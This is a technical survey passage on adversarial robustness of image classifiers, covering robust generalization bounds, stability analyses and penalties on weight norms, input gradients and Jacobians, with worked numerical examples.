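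Following the derivative through all of training takes a lot of computation. With 49,000 images in batches of 128, a run of 200 epochs has about 76,600 steps, and the calculation needs the weights (stored or recomputed) and second derivatives of the loss at each one. Following only a few steps takes less computation but gives a biased estimate. In the example, with $\eta = 0.5$ and the weight already settled at 2, the estimate of $d\theta^*/d\lambda$ is −1 after one step, −1.5 after two and −1.75 after three, while the true value is −2. Adversarial training adds another approximation. PGD moves pixels by the sign of a gradient, and the sign has zero derivative almost everywhere, so the calculation treats each perturbation as fixed even though it changes with the weights.

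All three uses make the validation figure optimistic, because the model is selected partly for how well it happens to suit those images. Suppose twenty settings all have a true robust accuracy of 53%. On 1,000 validation images with independent errors, the best of them would score about 56% on average. Real candidates share the same images and make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, and the 0.2-point difference that Rice and colleagues found suggests that it is slight when choosing among checkpoints of one run. The bias grows with the number of values tuned on the validation set. Bilevel optimisation of one penalty weight can overfit 1,000 images only slightly, but a scheme that learns a separate weight for every training example tunes thousands of values and can overfit the validation set as a network overfits its training set. The test set gives an unbiased figure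 only if it was not used in any of these choices. If a poor test result prompts another round of tuning, the test set has become a second validation set, and an unbiased final figure requires new data.

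## What robust generalization bounds measure

Training cannot directly minimise the robust generalization gap measured on held-out data, so the training objective needs a computable upper bound, $U$, in its place. Generalization bounds are the natural candidates for $U$, but most are far too large to predict the gap, and the reasons they are so large matter for any penalty built on them.

### How to read a bound

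Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a typical example. Take a loss that always lies between 0 and 1, a set $F$ of models fixed before anyone looks at the data, and $n$ training examples drawn independently from the distribution that future data will come from. Then, with probability at least $1 - \tau$, every model $f$ in $F$ satisfies

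$$R_D(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}},$$

where $R_S$ is the robust training loss, $R_D$ is the expected robust loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_S$ measures how flexible the set of models is under attack.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so theorists usually replace it in these bounds with the ramp loss. The ramp loss depends on the margin, which is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. It is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 once the margin reaches a chosen value $\gamma$. Since the ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error, an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the robust error rate.

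The probability is over the draw of the training set, so with $\tau = 0.05$ the inequality fails for at most one training set in twenty. At this confidence level, the last term is only 0.018 with 50,000 examples.

The inequality has to hold for every model in $F$ at once because training chooses a model by looking at the same data. But $\mathfrak{R}_S$ is then the same for every model in the set, so it cannot serve as a penalty. The usual solution is to take nested sets, such as models whose weights have norm at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, divide $\tau$ among them, and apply the theorem to each. Each model then gets the bound for the smallest set that contains it. The complexity term now depends on the model's own norm, which training can change, and the bound gains a small logarithmic term.

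A bound on the robust generalization gap is valid if it is at least as large as the gap, except with the allowed failure probability. It is informative only if it is also small. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 5 is valid but adds no information.

### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can match random noise. Give each training example a sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$, by tossing a fair coin. Then look for the model whose losses are high on the examples marked $+1$ and low on those marked $-1$. The robust version uses the loss after the attack:

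$$\mathfrak{R}_S = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\sup_{f \in F}\, \sum_i s_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)\right].$$

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A model with low loss on one random half of a sample and high loss on the other shows the same kind of difference. The largest such difference that the model class allows, averaged over random splits, can therefore be used to bound the gap.

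If $F$ contains a single model, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If every pattern of 0 and 1 losses is achieved by some model in $F$, the best model for a given set of signs has a loss of 1 on the examples with positive signs, about half of them, and 0 on the rest, so the complexity is 1/2. The bound then adds $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ to the training loss and is useless. Large networks can fit randomly assigned labels, so the set of all networks with a given architecture is close to the second case. Useful bounds have to restrict the set further, typically by limiting the size of the weights.

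Yin and colleagues point out that Rademacher complexity is also, up to constants, a lower bound on the largest gap of any model in $F$. It is therefore a good measure of the gap for the worst model in $F$, which may be very different from the model that training finds.

### Linear classifiers and dimension

For a linear classifier one can work out the effect of the attack exactly. Let the labels be $+1$ or $-1$ and the score be $\theta \cdot x$, so that the margin is $y\,\theta \cdot x$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, and each move costs $\epsilon|\theta_j|$. The margin under attack is

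$$y\,\theta \cdot x - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1.$$

Suppose the weights satisfy $\|\theta\|_p \le A$. With random signs, the extra term contributes at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1\,|\sum_i s_i|/n$ to the complexity. The largest $\ell_1$ norm that the constraint allows is $A\,d^{1/q}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and the average of $|\sum_i s_i|$ is at most $\sqrt n$. Hence

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\epsilon A\, d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

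Both complexities here are measured on the margins. Multiplying by the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the margin gives the complexity of the loss. Yin and colleagues also prove that the robust complexity is never below the clean one and never below a constant times the extra term, so the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless $p = 1$, where $d^{1/q} = 1$.

CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values per image and 50,000 training images. At a radius of 8/255 and with $A = 1$, the extra term is 0.0078 under an $\ell_2$ constraint and 0.00014 under an $\ell_1$ constraint. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the $\ell_1$ constraint, because a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm of up to 55. The tighter constraint helps only if some accurate classifier relies on few pixels.

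The factor of $\sqrt d$ also matters less when compared with the clean term. Under an $\ell_2$ constraint, the clean complexity is roughly $A$ times the typical Euclidean length of an input, divided by $\sqrt n$. If colour values run from 0 to 1 with a root mean square of 0.5, that length is about 27.7, while the attack adds 1.74, so the robust complexity is only about 6% higher than the clean one. Dimension matters most when inputs have many coordinates but a fixed Euclidean length.

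Yin and colleagues made versions of the MNIST digits with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, scaled so that every image kept its Euclidean length, and trained linear classifiers on 1,000 of them. The robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. In a separate experiment, a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty narrowed the gap, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. Their plots show only the gap, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty lowered the robust error on test data.

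*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm. The same argument applies because such an attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_{r^*}$, where $1/r + 1/r^* = 1$. If the classifier's weights are constrained in $\ell_p$ norm, a dimension factor appears only when $p > r^*$. An $\ell_2$ attack on an $\ell_2$-constrained classifier therefore adds no dimension factor, and the penalty norm should be chosen to suit the attack norm.

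### Why the inner maximum makes deep networks hard

The argument for linear models depends on a formula for the best attack. A deep network has no such formula, and without one the standard proofs for clean data fail when the data is attacked. Those proofs go layer by layer. They fix the inputs to each layer and count the essentially different outputs its weights could produce. Under attack, the inputs to a layer are not fixed, because the worst-case image depends on every weight in the network, including those in later layers.

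One response is to replace the robust loss with a surrogate that is easier to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a convex relaxation to get a computable loss that is never smaller than the robust error. If the absolute values of the entries in the first weight matrix sum to at most $b_1$, and the second matrix has a norm of at most $b_2$, the attack adds only $2\epsilon b_1 b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to their bound, with no explicit dependence on dimension. The bound limits the robust error on new data, but it includes the surrogate's training loss, which can be high even for a robust network, and more data does not remove that slack.

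Gao and Wang instead analysed the loss under the one-step fast gradient sign attack. A one-step attack can miss the worst perturbation, so its loss is at most the robust loss, and an upper bound on it is not an upper bound on the robust loss. *Bridging the Gap* objects to all such results on the grounds that a bound on the gap in a surrogate loss is not a bound on the robust generalization gap.

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bound the robust loss by replacing the attacker with a worst-case data distribution. An attack turns the data distribution into a new one by moving examples an average distance of at most $\epsilon$, so they bound the loss under the worst distribution within that average distance. These distributions include the result of every permitted attack, but also some that no attacker could produce, such as those where a few examples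 move a long way and the rest don't move.

The most ambitious attempts count models using a cover, which is a finite list of models such that every model in the set behaves almost like one on the list. The complexity grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length, so even very long lists can give usable bounds. *Bridging the Gap* compares earlier covers for the robust loss. One approach lists weight matrices without regard to the inputs, which adds a factor of at least the square root of the network's width. Another lists possible perturbations as well as models, which adds a factor of at least $\sqrt{Kd}$ for $K$ layers and input dimension $d$, or about 175 for ten layers and CIFAR-10 images.

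The paper's alternative, a uniform cover, is a single list of weight matrices that works for every input the attacker might create. It relies on a simple inequality that gets rid of the maximum. For two losses $g_1$ and $g_2$, some permitted input $x^\circ$ satisfies

$$\left|\max_{x'} g_1(x') - \max_{x'} g_2(x')\right| \;\le\; |g_1(x^\circ) - g_2(x^\circ)|.$$

Suppose $g_1$ has a higher maximum than $g_2$ and reaches it at $x^\circ$. The maximum of $g_2$ is at least $g_2(x^\circ)$, so the two maxima differ by at most $g_1(x^\circ) - g_2(x^\circ)$. Two networks that behave alike on every permitted input therefore have similar robust losses.

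The resulting bound on the robust generalization gap, up to constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{\tilde B\,\rho \prod_l \rho_l s_l}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_l \left(\frac{a_l}{s_l}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{n}}.$$

Here $\tilde B$ is the largest Euclidean length of an attacked input, and $\rho$ and $\rho_l$ limit the slopes of the loss and of layer $l$'s activation function. The spectral norm of layer $l$'s weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, is at most $s_l$, and the absolute values of the matrix's entries sum to at most $a_l$. Width and dimension otherwise affect the bound only through logarithms. Replacing $\tilde B$ with the largest length of a clean input gives a known bound for ordinary training, and *Bridging the Gap* concludes that standard and robust generalization have nearly the same complexity.

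Yin and colleagues proved that a factor of $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable for networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The bound in terms of $\tilde B$ is consistent with this result, because $\tilde B$ can exceed the clean length by $\epsilon\sqrt d$ and so already includes that factor.

I would treat the match with ordinary training somewhat cautiously, partly because of the choice of norm. A later version of the clean bound uses a matrix norm that can be up to $\sqrt d$ times smaller than $a_l$, and the difference is large when a layer's entries are all similar in size.

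The other is a delicate step in the proof. The best match on the list can change with the attacked input, but the input used to compare two networks depends on the chosen match. The published proof covers this circularity only briefly.

### The spectral bound and the penalty it suggests

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, avoid that difficulty by asking how far a small change in the weights can move the margin at any input at all. The inequality for two maxima then carries the answer over to the margin under attack. Their proof averages over random changes to the weights, an idea that later became a training objective in its own right. For an $\ell_2$ attack on a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, the robust error on new data exceeds the share of training examples with an attacked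 margin of at most $\gamma$ by no more than

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2 K^2 h \ln(Kh)\,\Phi + \ln(Kn/\tau)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right), \qquad \Phi = \prod_l \|W_l\|_2^2 \,\sum_l \frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

| Factor | Meaning | Can training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| $B + \epsilon$ | Largest Euclidean length of a clean input, plus the radius | No |
| $K$, $h$ | Number of layers, and units in the widest layer | No |
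| $n$ | Number of training examples | No |
| $\gamma$ | Margin an attacked training example needs in order to count as correct | Indirectly, by raising margins so that a larger $\gamma$ is affordable |
| $\Phi$ | Spectral complexity, from each layer's spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$ and Frobenius norm $\|W_l\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of squared entries) | Yes |

Training can act on $\Phi$ most directly. Multiplying out the product gives

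$$\Phi = \sum_l \|W_l\|_F^2 \prod_{j \ne l}\|W_j\|_2^2 \;\le\; K\prod_l \|W_l\|_F^2 \;\le\; K\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_l \|W_l\|_F^2\right)^{K}.$$

The first inequality holds because a spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the second because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The last expression depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares. The ordinary $\ell_2$ weight penalty therefore pushes down a ceiling on $\Phi$, and the suggested objective is

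$$R + \lambda\sum_l \|W_l\|_F^2.$$

Penalizing the spectral norms directly is closer to the original expression, because the two norms can differ greatly in a wide layer and the product compounds the difference.

Shrinking the weights does not by itself reduce $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$, however. Take two layers with spectral norms 2 and 3 and squared Frobenius norms 12 and 18, so that $\Phi = 12 \times 9 + 18 \times 4 = 180$. Halving every weight in the first layer cuts $\Phi$ to 45 and $\sqrt\Phi$ from 13.4 to 6.7, but it also halves every score, and so every margin. To keep the same training examples above the required margin, $\gamma$ must also be halved, which returns $\sqrt\Phi/\gamma$ to its original value. The penalty helps only if training finds weights with larger margins for their size. This fits the experiments on robust overfitting in which strong weight penalties closed the gap by making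 the network worse on both training and test data.

The bound is valid but nowhere near informative. Xiao and colleagues report values above $10^9$ for networks of the VGG type on CIFAR-10. Better weights could not rescue it. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\prod_l\|W_l\|_2$, and $\Phi$ is at least $K\prod_l\|W_l\|_2^2$. Putting these into the formula shows that, for any $\gamma$ that a training example could reach, the bound is at least

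$$K\sqrt{\frac{K h\ln(Kh)}{2n}}$$

before the constant hidden in the $O$. With 16 layers of 512 units and 50,000 examples this is about 14, whatever the weights. The expression would fall to 1 only with more than nine million examples.

Such a bound can still suggest a penalty if $\Phi$ rises and falls with the true gap, which experiments must test. Xiao and colleagues found that $\Phi$ was much larger for adversarially trained VGG networks than for normally trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights probably account for much of the difference between the robust and clean gaps, since the two bounds otherwise differ only in $\epsilon$. This correlation across two training methods does not establish that lowering $\Phi$ would narrow the gap.

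*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) offers a better comparison, which separates the effect of the attack from that of the weights by adding the clean gap of adversarially trained networks and the robust gap of normally trained ones. The clean gap is more useful, because a normally trained network usually fails on nearly all attacked images, seen or unseen, which makes its robust accuracy gap small but uninformative.

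### Algorithmic stability

All the bounds so far cover a whole set of models, but stability bounds cover only the model that a particular training procedure produces. Suppose we train a model on a set $S$, replace one example with a fresh one, and train again. If the model hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on any single example.

The expected gap equals the expected difference in loss on a new example $z$ between a model that was not trained on $z$ and one that was. To see this, let $S'$ be $S$ with example $z_i$ replaced by $z$. The model trained on $S'$ has the same expected loss on $z$ as the model trained on $S$ has on $z_i$, because each was trained on the example in question. Wang and colleagues use this average version. If the loss changes by at most $a$ per unit of movement in the weights, the expected gap is at most $a$ times the expected distance between the two trained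 models.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) gives an especially simple bound on that distance. The paper studies a network of computers that each train on their own data and average their weights with their neighbours', but the argument also works for one computer. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $b$ per unit of change in the input. Suppose also that we run gradient descent on $S$ and $S'$, with one example per step and a small enough step size $\eta$.

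1. Both runs start from the same weights, so the distance between them is 0.
2. When both runs use the same example without an attack, a step cannot move them further apart. This is a standard property of smooth convex losses.
3. With an attack, the two models can have different worst-case inputs, up to $2\epsilon$ apart. Their gradients then differ by up to $2b\epsilon$ more, and the step can add $2\eta b\epsilon$ to the distance.
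4. A step that uses the replaced example can add $2\eta a$. On average this happens in one step out of $n$.

After $T$ steps, the distance is at most $2\eta T(b\epsilon + a/n)$ on average, and so

$$\text{expected robust generalization gap} \;\le\; 2a\,\eta T\left(b\epsilon + \frac{a}{n}\right).$$

With $a = b = 1$, a step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.002 without an attack and 0.202 with an attack of radius 0.01. The extra 0.2 comes from a term that more data would not reduce. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), which introduced this kind of bound for the robust loss, attributes the extra generalization error to the same product of $\epsilon$ and the gradient's sensitivity to the input. The term probably overstates the gap for large training sets. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the Rademacher bound shows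 that the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows, at any fixed radius.

The bound depends on step size and training time only through their product $\eta T$, which gives a reason for early stopping. Hosseini and colleagues combine the bound with an optimisation error of order $1/(\eta T)$, plus a term for the noise of single steps. If all constants are set to 1 and that noise is ignored, the total is smallest at $\eta T = 1/\sqrt{\epsilon + 1/n}$. With 10,000 examples, this minimum is at $\eta T = 100$ without an attack and at about 10 with an attack radius of 0.01, so training should stop sooner when the attacker is stronger. In their simulations of logistic regression, with 100 training examples in 200 dimensions, the gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps.

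The extra term arises because the margin of an attacked linear classifier contains $-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight passes through zero. At that point the best attack on the corresponding pixel flips direction, and the slope jumps by $2\epsilon$. Gradient descent can therefore push two nearly identical models apart. An earlier analysis by Xing, Song and Cheng accounts for the kinks without using $\epsilon$ and gets a term proportional to $\eta\sqrt T$ instead of $\eta\epsilon T$. That term is smaller in long runs, but it does not depend on the attack radius, so it remains even when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues keep the $\eta\epsilon T$ term and make the rest of the bound depend on the data, through the variability of the gradients and the robust loss at the starting weights.

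Smoothing the loss is another way to deal with the kinks. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the robust training loss $R(\theta)$ with its Moreau envelope,

$$M(\theta) = \min_{\theta'}\left[R(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2\right],$$

which rounds off kinks over a distance set by $\mu$. For wide two-layer networks, ordinary adversarial training with exact attacks moves the weights by something of order $\eta\sqrt T + \eta T/n$ when one example changes, and smoothing removes the first term. With the numbers above and constants left out, that is a fall from 0.317 to 0.001. Each step becomes more laborious, because it has to solve the minimisation over $\theta'$. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) shows that TRADES has the same problem, since it too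 contains an inner maximum.

These results do not extend easily to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues train only the first layer and require a width that grows with $(\eta T)^2$. For general nonconvex losses, the standard argument with a constant step size gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Stability is also an awkward basis for a penalty because step size and training time, two of the main quantities in the bound, are settings of the training procedure rather than properties of the model.

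### A floor under the gap

An upper bound leaves open how small the gap could be. The smooth model that had fitted label noise, used earlier to separate the two parts of the total gap, is an instance of a general lower bound, which More and colleagues prove for squared error in a few lines. As before, $L$ limits how fast the model's output changes with Euclidean distance, and $\rho$ is the attacker's radius. Write $e_i$ for the size of the model's error on clean training example $i$. The attacker can raise this to at most $e_i + L\rho$. Squaring and averaging gives

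$$R \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i (e_i + L\rho)^2 \;=\; C + 2L\rho\,\frac1n\sum_i e_i + L^2\rho^2 \;\le\; \left(\sqrt C + L\rho\right)^2,$$

where $C$ is the clean training loss. The last step uses the fact that an average of errors is never larger than the square root of the average squared error.

For new data, let $\sigma^2$ be the label noise, the variance that remains in the label once the input is known. The expected squared error of any model equals $\sigma^2$ plus its average squared distance from the best possible prediction, so it is at least $\sigma^2$. An attack can only increase it. Subtracting the two results,

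$$\text{robust generalization gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt C + L\rho\right)^2.$$

This gives the earlier figure of 0.16, for noise of 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.04 and $L\rho = 0.1$. The lower bound shrinks as the model becomes more sensitive, to 0.09 at $L\rho = 0.2$ and to zero at 0.3, because a higher $L\rho$ allows a higher robust training loss. This moves part of the total gap into the attack increase. The total gap is still at least $\sigma^2 - C = 0.21$ for any value of $L$, as long as the clean training loss stays at 0.04, so the smaller bound is not a reason to prefer sensitive models.

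The result also limits how small a Rademacher bound can be. If a set of models contains one that overfits like this, the Rademacher complexity of the whole set cannot be small. In the example, with 50,000 training examples and a failure probability of 0.05, More and colleagues' inequality implies that the expected complexity is at least 0.069, so no valid upper bound on it can be lower.

The lower bound holds for any architecture, training method and number of examples, but it assumes squared error, labels and predictions between −1 and 1, a Euclidean attack, and a value of $L$ that holds over the whole region the attacker can reach. Most importantly, it requires real label noise and a training loss below the noise level. On a dataset where the image almost always determines the label, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and the lower bound is uninformative, even if the measured gap is large.

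Part of the argument also applies to cross-entropy. The expected cross-entropy on new data is at least the entropy of the label given the input, which is 0.325 for a two-class problem with 10% of labels flipped at random. A model with a clean training loss of 0.10 on such data has a total gap of at least 0.225, whether or not it resists attacks.

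## Penalties on weight norms, input gradients and Jacobians

We can compute the attack increase from the training data alone, so it is easier to penalise than the rest of the total gap. If we knew the worst-case perturbation in advance, we could add the resulting rise in loss to the clean loss and train without running an attack. This rise has an exact formula for a linear classifier but only approximations for deep networks. The approximations work well near each training input and can fail badly at the edge of the perturbation budget.

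### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

The Rademacher bound for linear classifiers used the fact that an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin $m = y\,\theta \cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$. For a budget in any norm, the $\ell_1$ norm is replaced by the dual norm of the weights, which Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define as

$$\|\theta\|_* = \max_{\|u\| = 1} \theta \cdot u.$$

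An attack $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,\theta\cdot\delta$, so multiplying the best $u$ by $-y\epsilon$ gives a permitted change that lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$. No permitted change lowers it further, because that would need a $u$ with a larger $\theta \cdot u$. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. It falls as the margin grows, so the same change also causes the highest loss:

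$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y\,\theta \cdot x + \epsilon\|\theta\|_*}\right).$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

A linear classifier with weights $(1, -2)$ gives the input $(2, 0)$, labelled $+1$, a clean margin of 2 and a logistic loss of 0.127. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the relevant dual norm of the weights is $1 + 2 = 3$. At radius 0.1 the attacker moves the input to $(1.9, 0.1)$, which lowers the margin by $0.1 \times 3$ to 1.7 and raises the loss to 0.168. At radius 1 the input moves to $(1, 1)$ and the margin falls to $-1$, so the classifier is wrong and the loss is 1.313.

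We can compare these exact values with a first-order estimate and an upper bound. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line in the margin. Its slope at a margin of 2 is $-1/(1 + e^2) = -0.119$, so lowering the margin by $3\epsilon$ adds $0.358\epsilon$ to the loss. The upper bound is $3\epsilon$, because the slope of the loss is never steeper than $-1$.

| Radius | Margin under attack | Robust loss | First-order estimate | Upper bound |
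|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.427 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 2.127 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.485 | 3.127 |

The linear estimate captures 88% of the rise in loss at radius 0.1 but only 30% at radius 1. The logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls, so the tangent at the clean margin underestimates the loss, and the error grows with the radius.

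Averaged over the data, the upper bound on the robust loss is the clean loss plus $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$, so the dual norm of the weights becomes a penalty. Suggala and colleagues prove this and also show that the attack increases the loss by at least $\tfrac12\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ times the clean error rate. This lower bound comes entirely from misclassified examples, where the slope is at least 1/2 in size. If the classifier makes no mistakes on clean data, the lower bound is zero, and the penalty may have little relation to the attack increase. For instance, multiplying the weights in the example by 10 raises the penalty at radius 0.1 from 0.3 to 3, but the margin under attack is then 17 and the robust loss is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. A large margin can compensate for large weights in the exact formula, where the dual norm is inside the loss, but not when the norm is a separate penalty.

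A weight penalty can still help when added to the robust training loss. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied which norm to penalise. They derived exact error formulas for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, in the limit where the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attacker changes them. Boundary error depends on the ratio of the weights' dual norm to their Euclidean norm and on how well the weights align with the true ones, but not on their overall scale. They conclude that penalising the dual norm can considerably improve both robustness and accuracy compared with other norms, and that the choice of norm matters more as the attack radius grows, at least when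 data is scarce.

### The input-gradient penalty

For a deep network, one can make the same straight-line estimate with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(x + \delta) = \ell(x) + \nabla_x \ell(x) \cdot \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

By the definition of the dual norm, the middle term is at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*$. Ignoring the remainder and adding a penalty weight $w$ gives the objective

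$$\frac1n \sum_i \left[\ell(x_i) + w\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x_i)\|_*\right].$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the linear classifier above, setting $w = 1$ gives the first-order column of the table.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, keep track of the remainder. They write $\omega(\epsilon)$ for its largest value over all inputs and all changes of size up to $\epsilon$, so that

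$$\ell(x + \delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon).$$

This is a true bound, and leaving out $\omega$ makes it an estimate. It also shows how far an input is from a mistake. If the loss is minus the margin, no attack of size below $\epsilon$ succeeds as long as

$$\frac{m(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon.$$

In the linear example, $\omega$ is zero and the left-hand side is 2/3, which is exactly the radius at which the margin in the table reaches zero. A small gradient alone does not ensure robustness, because flattening a model's outputs also shrinks the margin. For deep networks, Finlay and Oberman can only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so the inequality gives an approximate bound, not a guaranteed one.

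Their own penalty uses the squared norm, which they derive by changing the attacker. Instead of obeying a hard limit, the attacker pays a cost of $\|\delta\|^2/(2s)$, so larger changes are possible but cost more. Write $g$ for the dual norm of the gradient and $H$ for the largest curvature of the loss. An attack of size $t$ then gains at most

$$gt + \tfrac12 Ht^2 - \frac{t^2}{2s}.$$

If $sH < 1$, the gain is largest at $t = sg/(1 - sH)$, where it equals $\tfrac12\lambda g^2$ with $\lambda = s/(1 - sH)$. Nobody knows $H$ for a real network, so in practice one simply tunes $\lambda$. (Guarding against shifts in the data distribution leads to similar gradient penalties by a different route.)

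The standard way to train on a gradient penalty is double backpropagation, which computes the input gradient and then differentiates its norm with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman considered this too slow for large networks and used a finite difference instead. They took a short step in the direction of the gradient, divided the rise in loss by the length of the step to estimate the gradient's Euclidean norm, and squared the result. They trained a network this way on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than ordinary training. The finite difference also includes some of the curvature that the gradient misses. In the linear example, the Euclidean norm of the gradient is 0.267, but a step of 0.1 gives 0.294 because the loss gets steeper over the step.

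High confidence can make this penalty small even when the model is vulnerable to attack. With the example's weights again multiplied by 10, but the radius set to 1, the clean loss and the gradient norm are both below $10^{-7}$, so the objective is almost zero. The attack still lowers the margin from 20 to −10 and raises the loss to 10.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Wu and Li avoid this problem by penalising the sensitivity of the scores instead of the loss. The network's Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per class and one column per input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes with that coordinate. Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the Jacobian by 10, however confident the predictions are.

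To get from the loss gradient to the Jacobian, they use the chain rule, $\nabla_x\ell = J^\top \nabla_f\ell$, where $\nabla_f\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy its entries are $p_j$ for each wrong class and $-(1 - p_y)$ for the correct one. No entry exceeds 1 in size, and the Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt2$. For a Euclidean attack the first-order rise in loss therefore satisfies

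$$\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\|J\|_2\,\|\nabla_f\ell\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\epsilon\|J\|_F \;\le\; \tfrac12\epsilon + \epsilon\|J\|_F^2.$$

The second inequality replaces the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is easier to compute, and the last uses $ab \le \tfrac12(a^2 + b^2)$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the argument is shorter:

$$\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon\|J\|_{1,1}\,\|\nabla_f\ell\|_\infty \;\le\; \epsilon\|J\|_{1,1},$$

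where $\|J\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Wu and Li drop the constant $\tfrac12\epsilon$ and add an adjustable factor $\lambda$, so the two objectives are the clean loss plus the training average of $\lambda\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$ or of $\lambda\epsilon\|J\|_{1,1}$.

They call the penalised loss an approximate upper bound on the robust loss. It is approximate because the inequalities above, though exact, bound only the first-order estimate, which can be far below the true loss. For example, a single ReLU unit is enough to build a one-input network whose score stays at 2 until the input has increased by 0.05, then falls with a slope of −10. The Jacobian at the starting point is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attack of radius 0.5 lowers the score to −2.5 and raises the logistic loss from 0.127 to 2.579.

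Suggala and colleagues give a bound for two-class models with logistic loss that avoids this weakness by using the largest dual norm of the score's gradient anywhere within the perturbation budget, instead of its value at the training input. Finding that maximum requires a search much like the attack itself, and the main advantage of a gradient penalty is that it needs no such search.

Wu and Li also bound how much their penalised loss can rise on new data, using Rademacher complexity. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, their bound on the complexity of the clean loss is

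$$12\,r_1 R_x\sqrt{\frac{P}{n}}\left(\sqrt{|\ln(\cdots)|} + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\right),$$

where $r_1$ limits the average of $\|J\|_{1,1}$ on the training set, $R_x$ is the largest input value, $P$ is the number of weights and the logarithm depends on the weights' norm. A similar term covers the penalty. A smaller average Jacobian lowers the leading factor, which supports the penalty in principle, but the values are far too large to predict a gap. The network in their experiments has roughly 110,000 weights and 1,000 training images. At the smallest average Jacobian they report for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 76.7, the expression exceeds 12,000. It also concerns the penalised loss, so it would not strictly limit the robust loss even if it were small.

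### The experiments on MNIST

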